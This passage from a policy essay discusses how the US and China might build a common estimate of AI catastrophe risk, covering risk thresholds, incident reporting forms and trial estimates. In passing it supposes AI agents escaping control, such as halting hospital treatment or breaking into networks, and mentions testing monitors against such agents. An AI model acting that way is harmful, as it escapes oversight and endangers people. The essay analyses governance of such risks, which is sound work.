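On the other hand, a leader who never has anything to announce may lose interest. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides might pick something relatively easy, show results and build trust. But he was recommending agricultural trade, which he contrasted with AI, a subject he considered contentious. Easy agreements on soybeans may improve relations without making anyone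 more willing to disclose how an AI company's safeguards failed.

None of these mechanisms makes substitution inevitable, but together they suggest that it can happen without bad faith. Officials can all do their jobs properly and still produce twenty years of records that nobody can use to calculate a common estimate.

### Could a substitute be enough?

Some people would see nothing wrong with that, as long as the partial steps made AI safer. They would say governments should agree on capability levels and the safeguards each level requires, and not worry about the probability.

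In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI weigh the two approaches for companies and regulators. They think a limit on risk is more principled because it directly concerns the likelihood and severity of harm, so it can't restrict a capability that turns out to be harmless. It also lets people measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps them spend safety budgets consistently. And if a company sets the limit in advance, it can't decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

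But a limit on risk requires an estimate of risk, and Koessler and her co-authors consider current estimates highly unreliable. Companies know their models, governments have intelligence about attackers, and neither has the full picture. A company facing a strict limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. The researchers therefore recommend that, for now, companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. They want at least a rough estimate of risk behind each capability threshold, and they add that thresholds based on risk, capability and computing power "are not substitutes for each other".

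Companies haven't done much of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in April 2026 that most still used capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and often neglected outside factors, such as who might attack. Many companies also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework only 10 percent for stating its risk tolerance using scenarios and probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes making thresholds more quantitative with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors so that evidence about one updates the estimates of the others.

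In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds from the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Any company could still be stricter. For AI systems that speed up AI research, their method is to measure AI progress, work out the usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it, without estimating harm. They consider this compatible with what all three companies have written. It is probably the best example of a useful threshold that contains no probability, although someone still has to decide how large a break is too large.

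Whether two governments can manage without a common estimate depends on what they want to do. Suppose a safety rule costs C a year and removes a fraction f of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost D. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly probability of catastrophe is above

p* = C / (f × D)

In one example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a rule would halve its risk, and the two invented states reported yearly probabilities of 0.1 and 9.5 percent on their disclosure forms.

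| | Cheap rule | Expensive rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Break-even probability (p*) | 0.02% | 1% |
| State A, at 0.1% | Accepts | Refuses |
| State B, at 9.5% | Accepts | Accepts |

The two states' estimates differ by a factor of almost 100, but the states can still agree on the cheap rule because both estimates are above its break-even point of 0.02 percent. They can't agree on the expensive rule, because its break-even point falls between their estimates. Incident alerts, near-miss reports and tests before release are fairly cheap, while stopping the largest training runs or banning the release of powerful open models could cost far more than $50 billion a year.

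So a substitute can suffice for most of what governments are now discussing, and that is a good reason not to hold those measures up. It fails for the measures that would matter most if State B were right. (It would also fail for State A if the expensive rule turned out to be a waste of money, since State A would have no agreed figure with which to resist it.)

Two governments could agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still adopt different policies, because they might disagree on whether that probability is tolerable. Koessler and her co-authors cite a survey of the limits that regulators set on the likelihood of accidents killing 1,000 people. The limits range from 1 in a million a year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The activities differ, which explains some of the gap,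 but probably not all of a 100,000-fold difference.

### What analysts expect of Washington and Beijing

Analysts of the US-China talks mostly aim for less than a common estimate. VOA reported that before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship could allow. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution didn't expect a breakthrough in November but said even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

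All three could be right, because McGuire was describing the present limit, Sisson a possible future and Bresnick the next meeting. But their views imply different orders for the steps. If McGuire is right, the two governments should use the little goodwill they have on whatever is most useful by itself, since nothing may follow. If Sisson is right, they can start with something dull, such as a list of terms. Bresnick's conversation is closest in subject to a common estimate, because each side would have to explain why it is or isn't worried. It would work much better with something like a disclosure template, since without one both delegations could keep repeating that they take these risks seriously.

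At the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and China pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions only days before. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in an article that The Straits Times carried, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". During the trip, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

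Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. The Los Angeles Times raises the opposite concern, that Beijing could win concessions by claiming to be behind in AI. A negotiator who holds either view will read a proposed probability of catastrophe as a bargaining move.

### Terms first

Governments that begin by defining terms are following the order of the formula λ = E × r × b, since nobody can count break-outs before deciding what a break-out is. The OECD did this, publishing its definitions in 2024 and its reporting form in 2025. An official can also agree to a definition without admitting anything about the danger.

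Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting before they set up national schemes, because doing so afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". If 40 countries each designed their own form, analysts would have to convert all the records into a common format before comparing them. Companies would already have built software for each form, and lawyers would have learned its categories. Conversion also couldn't supply missing facts. If a country didn't record how long an agent ran before somebody stopped it, and the company has since deleted its logs, analysts can't recover that information.

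This is a strong argument for aligning early, but it is equally an argument against aligning early on the wrong thing. If 40 countries adopt a form without a usable field for exposure, they will have to change 40 systems to add one. To address both concerns, governments should agree quickly to keep raw facts, such as times, system versions and the commands that failed, because lost facts can't be recovered. They can leave the categories provisional, because analysts can sort old facts into new categories later.

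The main danger of starting with terms is that the work never ends. Any government can find another word to discuss, and the experts who are good at definitions may not know which terms matter for the calculation.

### Incidents first

Most progress between the United States and China has followed a scare. Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel, and the OpenAI break-ins gave officials a concrete event to discuss. A crisis gets the attention of leaders, who can overrule ministries that would otherwise argue for years. It also supplies facts, because officials who have just spent a week working out whom to call know much better than a committee what an alert should contain.

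Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects something like this for military AI, and dreads it. He told VOA that fatal mistakes will happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and he would rather people did the preparatory work first. States can't rely on waiting for a crisis to avert the worst outcomes, because the first crisis might be the catastrophe.

People also tend to design rules for the last incident. A scheme written in the month after the Hugging Face intrusion would probably cover agents that break into computer networks but leave out a chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen. A crisis is also a bad time to negotiate what both governments must disclose, because one usually has more to hide than the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market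 crash. Officials could answer that calmly today, but on the day of a market crash the answer would determine who looked guilty.

### A trial estimate first

In the third order, governments, or researchers working for them, would first try to estimate the probability of one narrow event. They would not intend to use the result, only to find out which terms and data the estimate needs. They would then negotiate about those.

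Anterola and colleagues show what this can reveal, although they compared companies rather than states. They estimate how much expected harm AI adds. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, first without AI and then with it, and take the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 10 percent succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15 percent, the total becomes $450 million, so AI has added $250 million. They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how people can get the model. The factor might be 0.2 for a company that serves only vetted customers and above 1 for a model that anyone can download.

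Their cyber calculation produced figures, but it also exposed a problem with terms. One estimate, which includes spending on defence, puts the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If an AI model made cybercrime 1 percent worse, it would add $5 billion by the first measure and $166 million by the second. A government with a limit of $1 billion a year would object to the model under the first measure and approve it under the second. California's $1 billion limit uses a third measure, the damage from a single incident. Delegations negotiating the definition of an "AI incident" could overlook the need to define "damage" as well.

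The biological calculation failed, which was arguably more useful. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any threshold, and they use their attempt to identify what evidence is missing. A government that read their paper would know which studies to fund.

They chose the attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors behind their cyber figures themselves, and they say the figures are illustrative, so these shouldn't be treated as measurements. They also wrote for three American companies with published policies, and two governments would find it harder to agree even on what to try.

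A trial between states could go as follows:

1. Researchers from both countries choose a narrow event well short of catastrophe, such as an escaped agent stopping treatment at a hospital for a day, and a period.
2. Two teams estimate its probability separately.
3. They compare their work and list every place where they had to guess, used a word differently or wanted a record that didn't exist.
4. Negotiators use the list to revise the definitions and the reporting form.

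Koessler and her co-authors point out that limiting the period to 12 months suits the business calendar but could exclude biological weapons, which may take several years to develop.

Somebody might leak the number, and a headline that Chinese and American experts give hospitals a 3 percent chance of disaster would frighten officials out of any further trial. The teams could reduce this risk by working unofficially, as the scientists who compiled the early nuclear glossary did, and by choosing an event that wouldn't humiliate either country. The first number might also anchor all later ones, which is a reason to use an event different from the catastrophe that governments eventually want to assess.

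A trial of this kind is the best of the three starting points for a common estimate, because it is the only one that tests whether the terms and records are useful. It could take a few researchers several months. The United States and China can decide who will receive urgent alerts without waiting for the trial, since an alert requires neither a probability nor a finished vocabulary. Companies can also start keeping their logs today. The long-term reporting form should wait for the trial, because governments will find it hard to change once companies have built their systems around it.

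### Who can agree where

The order also depends on which governments are in the room.

| Forum | United States | China | What it could settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Member | Not a member | Definitions and reporting forms for its members |
| International network of AI institutes | Member | Not a member | Test methods |
| Joint committee of ISO and the IEC | Takes part | Takes part | Voluntary terms and technical standards |
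| G20 | Member | Member | Political endorsement of a text written elsewhere |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Party | Party | Alerts, exchanges of tests and assumptions |
| United Nations | Member | Member | Reviews of the science; national reports |

The OECD's reporting form has a slightly wider base than the OECD's membership. The Global Partnership on AI approved it, and the contributors Perset and colleagues thank include people from India and Brazil, which are not OECD members, but nobody from China.

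China can still endorse ideas that began at the OECD. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from those of the OECD. But principles are much easier to adopt than a form that tells companies what to disclose. If a group of mostly Western countries sent China a finished form asking how many AI systems were running and where, Chinese officials might well see it as an attempt to gather intelligence.

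Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave a reason to let a smaller group start anyway. In a later paper (1998), they argued that states often cooperate more deeply if the most committed begin and admit others gradually, because reluctant members can't weaken the first agreement. OECD countries could therefore start keeping AI incident records first, and would probably agree on a better form. The argument is weaker for a common estimate. If China stayed out, the estimate would lack evidence from the second most important AI industry, and the government whose agreement mattered most would have had no part in it.

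A practical division would be for the OECD to work on detailed forms, for ISO and the IEC to handle the basic vocabulary, since Chinese experts can help write it there, and for only American and Chinese researchers to work on the trial estimate. The UN could give other countries access to the results, but Washington is unlikely to agree to anything new there because Trump opposes "globalist" rules.

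### Provisions that would make substitution harder

Governments can write some protection against substitution into the agreements. The most valuable provision is a duty to report exposure. Every developer above a certain size would tell its national authority each year how much its agents had run, including those that caused no trouble. The authority would publish only totals for each capability level, or could publish ranges if companies objected that even totals reveal too much. A range of 10,000 to 30,000 system-years would leave the incident rate uncertain by a factor of three, which is much better than not knowing it.

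The agreement should also have a review date, perhaps two years after it takes effect, since AI changes too quickly for a longer gap. A date alone achieves little, as the failed reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty show. The rule for what happens if a review fails matters more. If a failed review ended the agreement, a government could end it by stalling. It would be safer to keep the old form in force and have independent analysts publish the questions they couldn't answer with it. Governments could ignore that list, but they couldn't credibly claim that the form was working.

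A third provision would require a trial estimate every year or two, each time for a different pathway. States would submit their inputs simultaneously, as the climate panel advises for group judgements. A state could decline to give a probability, but it would have to say which input prevented it. "We have no record of how often monitoring software fails" would be a useful answer, though a state would be embarrassed to give it in three trials. To make manipulation harder, different experts could estimate different stages of the pathway, as Koessler and her co-authors suggest for companies, so that no one person controls the overall estimate.

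These provisions would make an agreement more demanding, so fewer governments would sign it, and those that did might send less candid reports. A clause stating that trial estimates create no obligations would attract more signatures, but it would also make it easier for governments to forget about the results. The clause is probably worth having for the first few trials, when the aim is to learn what the estimate requires.

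In Meyer and Rowan's theory, formal structures can stay decoupled from actual practice because nobody inspects them. If that is right, states could add another safeguard by exchanging 20 incident reports a year, with company names removed, and classifying each other's. This would take a few analysts one week. If a government refused even this, the others would have some reason to suspect that its own rules weren't being followed in practice.

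### How to tell which outcome is happening

An observer doesn't have to wait twenty years to see which way an agreement is going.

| What to look at | A common estimate is becoming more likely | Substitution is becoming more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | States publish totals or ranges | They publish only counts of incidents |
| Near misses | Governments report some that journalists hadn't found | Nearly every report concerns an event already in the news |
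| Definitions | They change after analysts find a problem | They stay the same or become vaguer |
| Reviews | They take place on time and alter the form | Governments postpone them or reissue the old text |
| Assumptions | States explain why their inputs differ | States publish conclusions without inputs |
| Use | Regulators cite the data when they make a decision | Leaders cite the agreement as proof that they have acted |

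By early December 2026, the observer would have seen more of what the last column lists than of what the middle one does. No government published its exposure, the US-China channel had no public definition of an incident, and the leaders had already described their talks as a success. But the channel was less than three months old, and the European air pollution convention would have looked no better that early on.

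Some changes are easy to misread. A sharp rise in reported incidents may be good news if it means that companies have started to report near misses. Convergence between two governments' probabilities is the easiest to misread, because they may have learned from the same evidence, bargained, or copied one another to avoid an argument. The observer should check what happened while the gap narrowed. The governments have probably learned something if the gap halved after a joint exercise in which defenders caught 27 of 30 test agents, but probably not if it halved in the month before a summit.
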